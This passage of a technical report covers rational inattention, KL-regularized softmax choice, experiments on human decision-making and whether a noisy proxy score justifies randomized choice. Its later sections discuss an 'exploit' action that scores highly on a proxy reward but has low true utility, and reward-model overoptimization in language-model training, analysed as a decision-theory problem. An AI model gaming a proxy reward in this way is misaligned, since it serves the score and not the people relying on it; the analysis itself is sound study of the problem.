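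They then simplify the problem by proving a lemma that an optimal chooser never takes the same action under two different beliefs. Suppose one signal would leave the commuter 70% sure that the bus is fast and another 80% sure, and she would board the bus either way. Telling the two signals apart adds to her information cost but never changes what she does, so merging them would lower the cost and leave her payoff the same. She therefore needs at most one signal per action, which serves as a recommendation that she always follows. Her information cost becomes λ times the mutual information between the state and her action. This mutual information is the average KL divergence of her behavior in each state from her average behavior.

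From here the algebra of KL-regularized choice solves the problem. For any set of weights q over the actions, the average KL divergence from q equals the mutual information plus the KL divergence of her average behavior from q. The second term is zero only when q is her average behavior, so she can treat q as one more thing to choose without changing the best outcome. For a fixed q, each state is a separate KL-regularized decision with q as the reference policy. The solution is softmax, and its value is λ · log Σ q_i · exp(v_i/λ). She then picks the q that makes the average of this value over all states as high as possible, and that q equals her average behavior. The result is Matějka and McKay's theorem:

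P(i in state v) = p0(i) · e^(v_i/λ) / Σ p0(j) · e^(v_j/λ)

Here p0(i) is her average probability of taking action i over the states she considers possible. These *action weights* depend on her initial beliefs and on λ, but not on which state occurs. If she cannot tell the options apart beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula is plain logit.

Matějka and McKay (2014) give an exact solution for a choice like the commuter's in their supplementary material. At λ = 0.5 she takes the bus on 28% of all days, 52% of fast days and 13% of slow days. She acquires 0.09 nats of information, at an information cost of 0.045. Her average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.566, a net gain of 0.02 after the information cost.

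She seems to make many mistakes, since she misses nearly half of the fast buses, but she never takes an option that she believes to be worse. When she boards the bus, she is 73% sure that it is fast, so it is worth 0.73 to her, against 0.5 for the train. When she takes the train, she thinks there is only a 27% chance that the bus is fast. She always chooses the strictly better option given her beliefs, and all the randomness comes from what she has learned. By contrast, an agent that decides by rejection sampling, as described earlier, will sometimes accept an action that it knows scores lower than another.

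Her 73% and 27% do not depend on her initial belief, as long as it lies between them. If she thought the bus was fast on only 20% of days, she would gather no information and never take the bus.

Sims's 2003 version gives the agent a fixed capacity for information instead of a price. As with a KL budget and a KL price, the two versions give different behavior only when the problem changes. If all payoffs double, the commuter who faces a price acquires more information and is 88% sure that the bus is fast when she boards. With a fixed capacity, she is still 73% sure.

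### Duplicates and new options

If her initial beliefs are fixed, an inattentive chooser obeys a version of Luce's axiom. The odds between two actions are the same in any two states where those actions have the same payoffs, whatever the payoffs of the others. Matějka and McKay prove that this condition, together with a similar one for actions with equal payoffs, is equivalent to their formula when the chooser sometimes takes at least three of the actions. But if the menu or her initial beliefs change, the action weights adjust, which can change the odds.

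Debreu's case illustrates this. Suppose the commuter thinks the bus is as likely to be fast as slow. At λ = 0.5 she takes the bus half the time and the train half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that she knows always runs at the same speed as the red one. Matějka and McKay prove that she treats the two buses as a single option, so she still takes the train half the time. The theory does not determine how she splits the other half between the buses, since any split gives her the same payoff and requires her to process the same amount of information.

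The buses don't have to be exact duplicates. If their speeds are independent, the train is the best option on a quarter of days, when both buses are slow. At λ = 0.5 she takes it on only 12% of days, because she uses most of her attention to compare the buses with each other. If one bus is always fast when the other is slow, she never takes the train.

Duplicate options distinguish rational inattention from plain logit, but random utility with correlated noise can account for them too. Adding an option distinguishes the theories more sharply, because under random utility a new option can never make an existing one more popular. Each chooser has a definite utility for every option, so anyone who picks the bus from a long menu would also pick it from a shorter menu that includes it.

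Under inattention, adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The commuter in the earlier example thinks the bus is fast on 20% of days, so she always takes the train without finding out anything. She then gets a third option, such as staying home to bet against the bus, which pays 1 if the bus is slow and loses 1 if it is fast. At λ = 0.5, she now takes the bus on 22% of days, bets on 78% and never takes the train. On days when the bus is fast, her probability of taking it rises from zero to 94%. The bet makes it worth learning how fast the bus is, and when she learns that it is fast, she takes it. Matějka and McKay use a more general version of this example to prove that random utility cannot always describe an inattentive chooser.

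### Each kind of noise has a matching cost

The reason the two theories give the same formula lies in how random utility adds up. Write W(v) for the average utility of the best option when the known parts of the utilities are v. For extreme-value noise with λ = 1 and an average of zero, W(v) = log Σ exp(v_i). This also equals the highest value, over all choice probabilities q, of

Σ q_i · v_i − Σ q_i · log q_i

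The second sum is the negative of the entropy of q, so an agent that maximized this expression would give up some payoff to keep its entropy high. The probabilities that maximize it are the random utility probabilities. The average gain from picking the best of several noisy utilities therefore equals what an agent without noise would achieve under an entropy penalty. Mathematicians call this relation convex duality. The identity between the best KL-regularized value and λ · log Z, from the beginning of this report, is the same relation with a reference policy included.

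*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) showed that the relation does not depend on extreme-value noise. Each noise distribution in a broad class has its own generalized entropy, a function that takes the place of ordinary entropy. The inattentive agent's information cost is the generalized entropy of its average behavior minus the average, over all states, of the generalized entropy of its behavior in each state. With ordinary entropy, this is the mutual-information cost.

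Their theorem holds in both directions. For any random utility model in the class and any distribution over the known parts of utility, some inattentive agent with a generalized entropy cost chooses each option with the same probability in every state. Conversely, every such agent matches a random utility model, provided that options it never takes get a utility of minus infinity. Adding a constant to each option's payoff converts one model into the other. For ordinary entropy with λ = 1, the constant for option i is log p0(i), the same shift as in the alarm-clock example. Probit also has a matching cost, as does *nested logit*, a model in which the noise terms of options in the same group are correlated.

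The nested logit cost is lower than the entropy cost for some kinds of learning. Information about one option in a group helps with the rest, as when a shopper who inspects one vegetable also learns something about how fresh the others are. Fosgerau and colleagues computed an example with five options, three in one group and two in another, whose payoffs were drawn independently from the same distribution. With the ordinary entropy cost, the agent chose each option 20% of the time and found the best one 28% of the time. With the nested cost, it chose each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each in the smaller group 17%, and it found the best one 35% of the time.

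If we allow any generalized entropy as the cost, rational inattention can reproduce every pattern of choice probabilities that random utility in this class can produce, at least with the menu and beliefs held fixed. A good fit to such data is therefore not evidence that information is costly to choosers, or that they are fully informed but vary in their tastes. The two theories can make different predictions when the menu changes. Fosgerau and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses one option 29% of the time from a menu of three and 51% of the time after a fourth is added. The new option has a high payoff in exactly the states where the old one has a low payoff, so it becomes worthwhile to learn enough to alternate between them. With the nested cost, the share rises from 29% to 57%. The equivalence also does not cover every theory of costly information, because some cost functions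 are not generalized entropies.

### Low expectations or a dislike of buses

The commuter who thinks the bus is fast on 40% of days takes it as often on fast days, and as often on slow days, as a second commuter in the random utility model. The second commuter always knows how fast the bus is, but she dislikes buses by a fixed amount of 0.46, and her tastes vary from day to day with extreme-value noise of scale λ = 0.5. An economist who fits ordinary logit to the first commuter's choices would conclude that she dislikes buses, when the real reason for her choices is that she doesn't expect buses to be fast.

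Suppose the newspaper then reports that the bus is fast on 60% of days, and both women believe it.

| | Takes the bus on fast days | Takes the bus on slow days |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive, expects a fast bus on 40% of days | 52% | 13% |
| Inattentive, expects a fast bus on 60% of days | 87% | 48% |
| Informed, dislikes buses, before and after the report | 52% | 13% |

The inattentive commuter becomes far more likely to take the bus, even on days when it is only as fast as before. The informed commuter ignores the report because she already knows each day's speed.

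Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, combine random utility and rational inattention in one model, in which choosers know part of each payoff and can learn about the rest at an information cost. If that cost is zero, the model reduces to ordinary random utility. Economists rarely know what people expect, but Kristensen and Zhu prove that they can recover even choosers' initial beliefs from their choices when choosers do not differ in unobserved ways and the observed conditions vary enough. If choosers do differ in unobserved ways, economists can recover the beliefs only by assuming that they are not too far from the truth.

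The choice of model also matters for predictions. Zhu (2026), in *Estimation of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, compared the combined model with ordinary logit in an experiment calibrated to Canadian travel data. The two fitted the observed choices about equally well, but the combined model came closer to the true preferences over uncertain travel time and better predicted how travelers would respond to shorter trips. This comparison requires knowing the true preferences, which is possible in a calibrated experiment but not with real travelers. The result therefore shows the errors that come from using the wrong model, but not which model people follow.

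The two commuters would also respond differently to a change in the cost of information. Suppose an app halves that cost, so that the inattentive commuter's λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while expectations stay at 40%. The inattentive commuter would catch 81% of fast buses instead of 52%, and board a slow one on 7% of slow days instead of 13%. The informed commuter would have no use for the app, and her λ would stay at 0.5 because it measures only how much her tastes vary.

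## Do information costs describe how people and machines choose?

The two commuters respond differently when the cost of information falls, and experimenters can create similar changes by shortening the time for a decision, raising the reward for getting it right or making the options harder to tell apart. Several groups have done this with people who solve puzzles, learn key presses, find their way through mazes or judge whether a screen shows more red balls than blue. People do behave like limited agents that fall back on habit, but the cost that leads to softmax choice, with one fixed rate per nat, fits their behavior less well.

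### Falling back on habit

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) had 30 people solve timed visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and the participant had to set the colors of three central circles so that at least one of them matched each patch. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds, each person did 285 trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long a trial would be.

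Ortega and Stocker fitted the KL-regularized rule to each person separately, using how often that person gave each answer overall as the reference policy. Each puzzle had its own scores for the eight answers, but β depended only on the duration, so one number per duration had to account for the change in every puzzle. The rule fit quite well, with an average divergence of 0.035 bits between the fitted and observed choices. The error was 0.050 bits for plain softmax, which has no reference policy. When time runs short, plain softmax predicts that people spread their choices evenly over the eight answers, but they drifted toward the answers they gave most often, as the KL-regularized rule predicts.

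β rose by roughly the same amount each time the duration doubled. The random-walk model of two-way choices that Ortega and Braun discuss has β growing in proportion to time, so extra seconds helped these players less than that model implies. (With three durations, it is hard to tell a logarithm from other curves that flatten out.)

The fitted "utility" scores partly reflect what the players had learned, not only what they wanted. All wrong answers were equally bad, but the fit gave them different scores. For one puzzle the players had never practiced, the scores were nearly equal across answers. The players had as much reason to solve that puzzle as the others, but they did not know its answer. The model therefore describes someone recalling an answer under time pressure better than someone working out a new one.

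Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, used the design of the task to control participants' habits. Their 200 participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. The theory they tested uses the mutual-information cost, so the reference policy is the participant's own average behavior. It predicts that if a key is useful for one image, participants will tend to press it for the others too. In one condition, one key earned a reward for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that earned a reward just as reliably. An agent without an information cost has no reason to prefer either key, but people favored the shared one. In another condition, one image appeared three times as often as the others. When participants made mistakes on the rarer images, they pressed the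 frequent image's key more often than the other wrong key.

Lai and Gershman then cut the response time from two seconds to one. The mutual information between image and key fell by half a standard deviation. Participants made more mistakes, but only by wrongly pressing the key that was right for most images. Two rival models of learning, one with a working-memory component, predict neither this pattern nor the preference for shared keys.

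The preferences were modest, at 0.15 to 0.34 standard deviations. Several versions of the information-cost model fitted almost equally well, so Lai and Gershman chose among them by which patterns each could reproduce. The experiment is good evidence that people favor common actions, but weaker evidence about how β adjusts as they learn.

### The cost of planning a route

A decision can take hours of search and yet move the agent less than one nat from its default, as in the chess example. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, met the same difficulty in mazes, where the first step is a choice among four directions and can never be more than 1.39 nats from a random default. They therefore applied the KL penalty to the whole plan. Their agent imagines what it would do in each square of the maze and incurs a penalty for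 every square where the imagined policy departs from random movement. It can leave distant parts of the plan vague and fill them in later, just as a traveler packing a bag doesn't yet think about how to get from airport security to the gate.

In the first experiment, 50 people solved 50 mazes, and Ho and colleagues timed the pause before the first key press. The model's planning cost explained 12% of the variation in average pause between mazes. The number of squares examined by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, explained 0.3%. In a regression with eight predictors, the planning cost improved the fit more than any other predictor. The information (KL) cost of the first step alone, calculated with the method of Ortega and colleagues, had no detectable effect (p = 0.36). The cost of the whole plan therefore predicted a small part of the variation in how long people thought, but the information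 cost of the first step did not.

In a second experiment, with 60 people, the player's marker jumped to a random square in the middle of a maze. People took longer to press the next key when the KL divergence between the model's plans before and after the jump was larger. But they also took longer after longer jumps, and when Ho and colleagues included jump length in the analysis, the test statistic for the KL term fell from 24.7 to 4.8. People may need more time to find a marker that has moved farther.

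### Higher stakes

The most demanding tests come from economics. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed people 100 red and blue balls on a screen and paid them according to the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and always been right, but few did. The published version (Dean and Neligh, 2023) has the same conclusions.

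Dean and Neligh's first experiment, with 28 people, tested whether adding a new option can make an old one more popular, as the bet did for the commuter who never used to take the bus. The screen had either 49 or 51 red balls. A safe option paid 50 points, and a second option paid slightly more than that with 51 red balls and less with 49. Each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $20. When there were 51 red balls, people chose the second option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a bet that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. After that, people chose the second option 56% of the time when there were 51 red balls. This contradicts random utility and any theory in which people get a noisy impression whose quality they cannot change.

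In the second experiment, 52 people chose between one option that paid if 49 balls were red and another that paid if 51 were. The reward for a right answer varied from 5 to 95 points. Under the entropy cost, the odds of being right are exp(reward/λ), so the accuracy at one reward determines λ and therefore the accuracy at every other reward. The table applies this formula to the pooled choices.

| Reward (points) | Observed accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the 5-point result | λ implied by observed accuracy (points per nat) |
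|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | over 99.9% | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.9% | 86 |

People tried harder for more money, as every rational-inattention model predicts, but the increase was far smaller than a fixed price per nat implies. The implied price rises twelvefold across the table. Part of that rise could come from pooling people with different costs, which would flatten the curve even if each person followed the formula. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each person's accuracy between pairs of rewards. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the entropy cost predicts and 8 a stronger one. However, 81% of the participants showed no significant violation of the conditions for having *some* information cost, which are that people use what they learn sensibly and don't become less accurate as the reward rises.

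The opposite assumption, a fixed capacity for information, also fails, because it predicts the same accuracy at every reward. People's behavior falls between a constant cost per unit of information and a fixed capacity. Dean and Neligh modeled this by raising the entropy cost to a power, which they estimated at 4.2, so learning twice as much costs about 19 times as much. A power of 1 would give a constant cost per unit, and a very high power would act like a fixed capacity. On a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better), this cost scored 55, compared with 379 for the ordinary entropy cost.

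The stakes were also small, because only one of each person's 200 questions counted for payment. Even at 95 points, perfect accuracy was worth about five cents more per question. That may explain why so few people counted the balls, but it doesn't explain why accuracy barely changed when the reward rose nineteenfold.

### States that look alike

Matějka and McKay's theorem implies that an inattentive chooser's behavior in a given state depends only on the payoffs in that state and on her average behavior, not on whether the state resembles another with different payoffs. In a fourth experiment, Dean and Neligh varied the number of red balls over as many as 20 values around 50 and paid 23 people $10 for correctly saying whether there were more than 50. The entropy cost predicts as many mistakes with 41 red balls as with 50, but accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball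 of distance from 50.

This failure concerns the very property that singles out the entropy cost. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, study a family of *posterior-separable* costs, which have the form

cost = average of T(beliefs after the signal) − T(initial beliefs)

where T is a strictly convex function that takes a higher value when beliefs are more certain. If T is the negative of entropy, the result is the familiar mutual-information cost. Caplin and colleagues prove that within this family, entropy is the only choice of T for which people's behavior stays the same when states with equal payoffs merge into one. They regard this as an ideal, since such a chooser attends only to what affects her payoff. But it also means that no member of the family can explain the results with 41 and 50 red balls unless it gives up the entropy cost.

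Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford proposed an information cost that depends on how similar the states are. They group states into overlapping *neighborhoods* and assign a cost to distinguishing states within each one. In the version that Dean and Neligh fitted, one neighborhood contains every state, and each pair of adjacent numbers, such as 50 and 51, forms another. Telling 50 from 51 therefore has an extra cost that telling 41 from 60 does not. This version fitted the fourth experiment much better than the entropy cost, scoring 326 against 485 on the same measure as before. It doesn't explain the weak response to rewards, because with only two states it reduces to the entropy cost. To fit both experiments together, Dean and Neligh needed neighborhoods as well as a cost that grows faster than the entropy cost as people become more certain.

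Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, works out what similarity costs imply when the state varies continuously, like the brightness of a light. If p(θ) is the probability of answering "brighter" at brightness θ, the cost at each point is λ times

p′(θ)² / (p(θ) · (1 − p(θ)))

where p′ is the slope of p. A sudden jump from never to always answering "brighter" is infinitely expensive, so the chooser changes her answer gradually. Zhang proves that if all states are equally likely and the payoff from answering "brighter" increases with θ, the best response is an S-shaped curve, unless she learns nothing at all. Psychologists have recorded S-shaped curves in such tasks for a long time, usually attributing them to noise in perception. Zhang's version adds that higher rewards make the curve steeper.

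Posterior-separable costs also predict that the beliefs on which a chooser acts, like the commuter's 73% and 27%, do not depend on her initial beliefs as long as she keeps looking. Dean and Neligh tested this with 54 people by raising the initial probability of one of two states in steps from 50% to 85%. People predicted to keep looking mostly acted on the same beliefs as before, and only one of six comparisons differed significantly at the 10% level. The theory predicted that the others would stop looking and always choose the favored option. About 30% of them did, compared with at most 13% of those predicted to keep looking.

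### Language models

Such tests should be easy to run on language models, because an operator can set how much a model reasons before it answers and ask it the same question thousands of times. Yet no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted a KL or mutual-information cost to a language model's choices at several levels of reasoning effort, as Ortega and Stocker did for people at several time limits. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest in subject, but it runs all three of its models at low effort, so its data cannot show whether choices sharpen with more reasoning.

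Other studies vary effort without an information cost. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gave a model 1,200 problems in which it could accept, reject or continue, and measured how much payoff each decision lost compared with the best one. Thinking reduced the loss from continuing when it was best to accept. It also raised the average price of a decision from $0.00031 with thinking off to $0.00075 at high effort, and the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. The study measured computation by its price and delay, not in nats.

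More reasoning does not always move choices steadily in one direction. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) ran 285 prompts on several models, four times at each effort setting, and counted how often a model put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing physical consequences. Several models made fewer such choices at higher effort, but there was "no universal monotonic dose response". In the simplest information-cost model, effort changes β but not the options' scores, so the odds between any two options should move steadily in one direction as effort increases. If reasoning also changes how a model evaluates the options, a higher β alone cannot represent the effect of effort.

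Some researchers deliberately build an information cost into a model. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) trains models to reason more briefly by penalizing the information in their reasoning instead of penalizing every token, the short unit of text that a model writes at each step, equally. It argues that an equal penalty encourages a model to drop tokens that the solution needs. But a model trained under an information cost is not evidence that models have one naturally. Neither is the softmax step with which a language model picks each token, because the operator sets its temperature and the step would produce random-looking output even if computation required no resources.

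### From description to advice

People may not make good use of their limited attention. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) analyzed millions of online chess moves and compared the gain from thinking longer about a move with the loss of time for later moves. Strong players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves, and players with less time departed further from the ideal. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) asked people what they would pay to make a task easier. The amount rose with the reward for accuracy, but by less than it would if people judged their own attention costs correctly, and experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the bias. A λ estimated from behavior can therefore reflect both people's limits and their mistakes about those limits.

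But suppose the estimates were perfect. A participant in Dean and Neligh's second experiment who is right 75% of the time at 95 points loses about 24 points per question on average. If she gets a device that counts the balls instantly, she should use it and always answer correctly, whatever her earlier error rate. The information-cost model implies the same, because λ falls to zero when information is free. Ortega and Stocker's fitted model likewise predicts that most of their players would choose perfectly with unlimited time. Evidence that limited agents choose softly therefore doesn't show that an agent with ample computation should do the same.

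These experiments also could not have shown any benefit from choosing softly. The experimenters awarded exactly the points they announced, so a higher score was always better for the participant, and nobody faced an option like the exploit C in the running example.

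## Does a noisy proxy justify choosing softly?

The participants in those experiments could trust their scores, but most agents act on estimates. A parent choosing a school sees inspection results, and a language model in training gets a learned measure of preference. An agent that knows its score is noisy should correct the score, then take the action with the highest corrected score. Errors in the original score mean that its highest-scoring action may not be the best one, but it does not follow that the agent should use the softmax rule, spreading its choices more widely when the score is noisier.

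### Discounting the score

Write X for an action's true utility and Z for the error in its score, so that the proxy is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true utility of an action with proxy score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + k · (s − E[X] − E[Z]),  with k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The factor k is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between actions. Statisticians call the correction *shrinkage*, because it pulls every score toward the average. With k = 1/2, an action that scores 3 points above average probably scored that high partly because of error, and the agent should expect it to be 1.5 points better than average. The formula also holds approximately when X is normal and the errors all fall within a narrow range.

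In the running example, the proxy scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Suppose the agent believes that true utilities and proxy errors both have mean 0 and variance 1 for every action. Correcting for the errors halves the scores to 0, 0.5 and 1.5. C still ranks first, so the agent should always choose it. Under these beliefs, the KL-regularized policy at λ = 1 has an expected true utility of only 0.14, compared with 1.5 for always choosing C.

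Randomizing cannot help here, because the expected utility of a randomized choice is the average of the actions' expected utilities, weighted by the probability of choosing each action, and an average is never higher than its highest term. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the Bayesian argument against randomization. It applies to any agent that assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and maximizes expected utility. Such an agent may toss a coin to break a tie, but it never gains by doing so.

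In fact C has a true utility of −5, so following its own reasoning would serve the agent very badly. The mistake is in its beliefs about the errors. An error of 8 points is eight standard deviations, and normal noise produces one that large less than once in a thousand trillion draws. Gao and colleagues reason the same way from data. If such noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the proxy, but in their experiments it rose and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

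Noise matters to an agent that already has another reason for a KL penalty. If each nat of divergence from p0 lowers its true utility by λ units, it should maximize k · E_p[U] − λ · KL(p‖p0), which gives the softmax rule with a temperature of λ/k on the raw score. With k = 1/2, the temperature doubles to 2λ. But if the agent has no other reason for the penalty, λ is zero, so the temperature is zero however noisy the score.

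### Unequal noise

Scores are rarely equally reliable for every action. Suppose the errors for A and B have a variance of 0.25, because the agent has often seen such actions, while the errors for C have a variance of 9. Then k is 0.8 for A and B but 0.1 for C. The corrected scores are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, so B is now the best choice. The agent avoids the exploit without a KL penalty or randomizing.

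If the noisiest actions are also the rarest under p0, shrinkage looks like a penalty for departing from the reference policy, but it differs in two ways. First, the discount is proportional to the score, whereas a KL penalty subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the score. If C scored 30 instead of 3, its corrected score would be 3 and the agent would choose it. Second, shrinkage pulls scores toward the average from both sides. An action that scores −3 with an error variance of 9 is corrected to −0.3, which puts it ahead of a well-measured action corrected from −1 to −0.8. Among bad options, shrinkage therefore favors the ones the agent knows least about, which a KL penalty would never do.

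### The reference policy as evidence

For noise to produce a penalty tied to p0, the reference policy has to say something about quality. Suppose p0 imitates people who tend to choose better actions more often. Before seeing any score, the agent expects action a to have a true utility of m + c · log p0(a), where c measures how strongly popularity indicates quality. With equal normal noise, shrinkage now pulls each score toward this expectation instead of toward a common average. The corrected score is

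(1 − k) · (m + c · log p0(a)) + k · U(a)

Dividing by k and dropping the constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, leaves

U(a) + λ · log p0(a),  with λ = c · Var(Z) / Var(X)

Here λ increases with the noise in the proxy, as the distrust rationale suggests it should. But the agent takes the action with the highest total instead of sampling. The table compares the corrected scores. Its last row uses m = 0, c = 1 and equal variances, so λ = 1.

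| What the agent believes about the score | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 1 | 3 | C |
| Equal noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | C |
| Much more noise for C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | B |
| Equal noise, and p0 indicates quality | −0.05 | −0.66 | −1.95 | A |

In the last row the maximizing agent always takes A, whereas the KL-regularized agent with the same λ still sometimes takes B and C. As λ falls, the maximizing agent's choice jumps from A to B at 0.453 and from B to C at 0.435.

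The term log p0 is also a doubtful measure of quality when the actions are texts. Each additional word can only lower the probability of the exact text, so the term penalizes a long reply even when the question needs one.

### Where the sampling comes from

Writing out the KL divergence separates the two things the penalty does:

E_p[U] − λ · KL(p‖p0) = E_p[U + λ · log p0] + λ · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the agent's policy. The first term on the right is the average of the score we just derived, and an agent could maximize it by always taking one action. Only the entropy term rewards the agent for varying its choices. At λ = 1 in the running example, the KL-regularized policy averages −0.443 on the first term, against −0.105 for always taking A, but its entropy of 0.616 gives it the higher total. A noisy proxy is a reason to change the scores in the first term, but it doesn't explain why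 an agent should value unpredictability in itself.

The agent can sample from the KL-regularized policy by adding its own noise. It computes U(a)/λ + log p0(a) for each action, adds an independent draw from the standard extreme-value distribution, and takes the action with the highest total. The resulting choices follow the policy exactly, by the alarm-clock argument for random utility. The noise in that argument represented tastes that an observer couldn't see, but here the agent generates it. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which is named after the Gumbel distribution, another term for the extreme-value distribution. A computer can generate each draw as −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

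Suppose the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which give noise terms of 0.37, 2.25 and 0.67. At λ = 1, the noise changes the totals from −0.11, −1.31 and −3.91 to 0.26, 0.94 and −3.24, so the agent takes B this time. Engineers use this method because it is convenient. *FlashSampling* (2026) uses it to choose a language model's next token, keeping only the highest noisy score so far to avoid computing the whole softmax distribution. But the noise carries no information about which action is better. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) notes that the size of the winning total is statistically independent of which option wins, so an unusually high winning total in the running example is no evidence that the agent has picked a good action.

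This added noise is separate from the noise in the proxy, though the two are easily confused. Suppose two actions have true utilities of 0 and 1, and each proxy score has an independent extreme-value error with λ = 1. An agent that always takes the higher score picks the better action 73% of the time. To an observer who knows the true utilities, it looks like a softmax agent, although it never randomizes. If the agent instead applies the softmax rule to the noisy scores, again with λ = 1, it picks the better action only 66% of the time, because randomizing adds more noise to the choice.

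### Acting on one draw from a posterior

An agent also samples if it treats the KL-regularized policy as a set of beliefs and draws its action from them. Suppose, in line with the Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues proposed, that the policy at λ = 1 gives the probability that each action is the right one.

If exactly one action is right, drawing from the posterior finds it only 62.4% of the time, while always taking A finds it 75.7% of the time. People still often choose by drawing this way, which psychologists call probability matching. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched probabilities, while rats nearly always chose the more likely option.

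A better reason to act on a random draw is to learn from the result. In *Thompson sampling* (Thompson, 1933), an agent draws one set of utilities from its posterior, takes the best action under that draw, observes the result and updates its beliefs. If those beliefs are independent extreme-value distributions with centers U + λ · log p0 and the same spread λ, the procedure is equivalent to adding noise and taking the maximum, so the agent's choices follow the KL-regularized policy.

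Icard's example is a diner who returns to the same restaurant. Trying an unfamiliar dish can be worthwhile because it informs later orders, but that benefit is gone on the last visit. Even on earlier visits, a diner who could work out every sequence of orders would have a best plan that needed no randomizing, and Thompson sampling is a substitute for that plan that takes less computation. Such exploration has no benefit for a language model whose replies nobody rates.

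### Paying for a better signal

*Better may be worse* (Mattsson, Voorneveld and Weibull, 2004) combines noise, optimal choice and the softmax formula in one model. A person choosing a school, a doctor or a pension plan gets a noisy signal of how good each option is. She can make the signals more precise, at a cost, by studying the options or hiring an expert. The noise has an assumed shape, whereas in rational inattention she designs her own signals.

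Mattsson and colleagues prove that she should choose the option with the highest signal if, roughly speaking, a higher signal is always stronger evidence of higher utility. This condition is also nearly necessary. Matějka and McKay explain that if the errors are independent extreme-value draws with the same spread, her choice probabilities follow the logit formula in the *true* utilities. Her choice is still deterministic given what she knows, and the formula contains no reference policy. The λ in the formula is the spread of the errors that remain after she has chosen how much precision to acquire.

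So her λ depends on the cost of information, but no one should advise her to apply it a second time. Mattsson and colleagues show that in the signal model, better options can leave the chooser worse off, even when she picks the best precision. The effect is easiest to see with precision fixed. Suppose two options have true utilities of 3 and 0 and the errors have λ = 1. She picks the better option 95% of the time and gets 2.86 on average. If the worse option improves from 0 to 1, she mistakes it for the better one more often, and her average falls to 2.76. Matějka and McKay point out that under their information cost, higher payoffs never lower expected utility. In the signal model, the best precision can also jump when its cost changes slightly, so a small fall in the cost could suddenly make her choices much sharper.

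### Premises that would support randomizing

Noise in the proxy justifies discounting its scores, and discounting them more for actions whose scores are less reliable. Randomizing is justified only if the agent's situation violates one of the assumptions in Icard's argument.

Limited memory is one way to break them. Eysenbach and Levine consider a doctor who prescribes one drug at each visit until the patient recovers. The doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that the first drug is the cure and a 20% chance that it is the second. If the doctor can't remember earlier visits and so chooses the same way each time, always prescribing the first drug never cures one patient in five. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs, here 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an average of 1.8 visits. This is a softmax policy for a suitable choice of score.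 But a doctor who keeps notes would try the first drug and then the second, for an average of 1.2 visits, and would have no reason to randomize.

Icard argues that limited memory can justify randomizing even for an agent that is ideal in every other way. In one of his examples, a coin lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and the agent can remember only its current guess about which. The best rule without randomness is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% forever after. After 500 tosses, either kind of coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once, so the guess is hardly better than chance. If the agent instead switches back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3% each time it sees heads, it is right at least 77% of the time. This argument for randomness rests on the agent's limits, so it belongs with the information-cost rationale, though it involves no KL penalty.

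The distrust rationale needs other premises, one of which is that the proxy tends to make larger errors, and to overestimate, on actions that p0 rarely takes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If the expected error of an action is λ · log(1/p0(a)), subtracting it as a discount gives U + λ · log p0 again. The agent would still choose the action with the highest total, because the discount depends on the action and not on how often the agent takes it.

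Another premise is that actions may do harm that the proxy leaves out and to which the agent cannot assign probabilities. The agent might then judge a policy by its worst case. Suppose that one of two actions gives +1 and the other −1, and the agent has no idea which is which. Either action alone has a worst case of −1, while a fair coin toss between them averages 0 in both cases. Randomizing helps here because a policy's value is the lowest of several averages, and a mixture can have a higher minimum than any single action. If the agent also knows that the average hidden harm under p0 is acceptable, the reference policy matters too, because an action that p0 takes once in a thousand times could do a thousand times the average harm without anyone having noticed.

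Finally, an adversary may choose the proxy's errors in response to the agent's policy. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the policy that maximizes score plus entropy is the best defense against one such adversary.

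## When does distrust of the proxy justify staying near a trusted policy?

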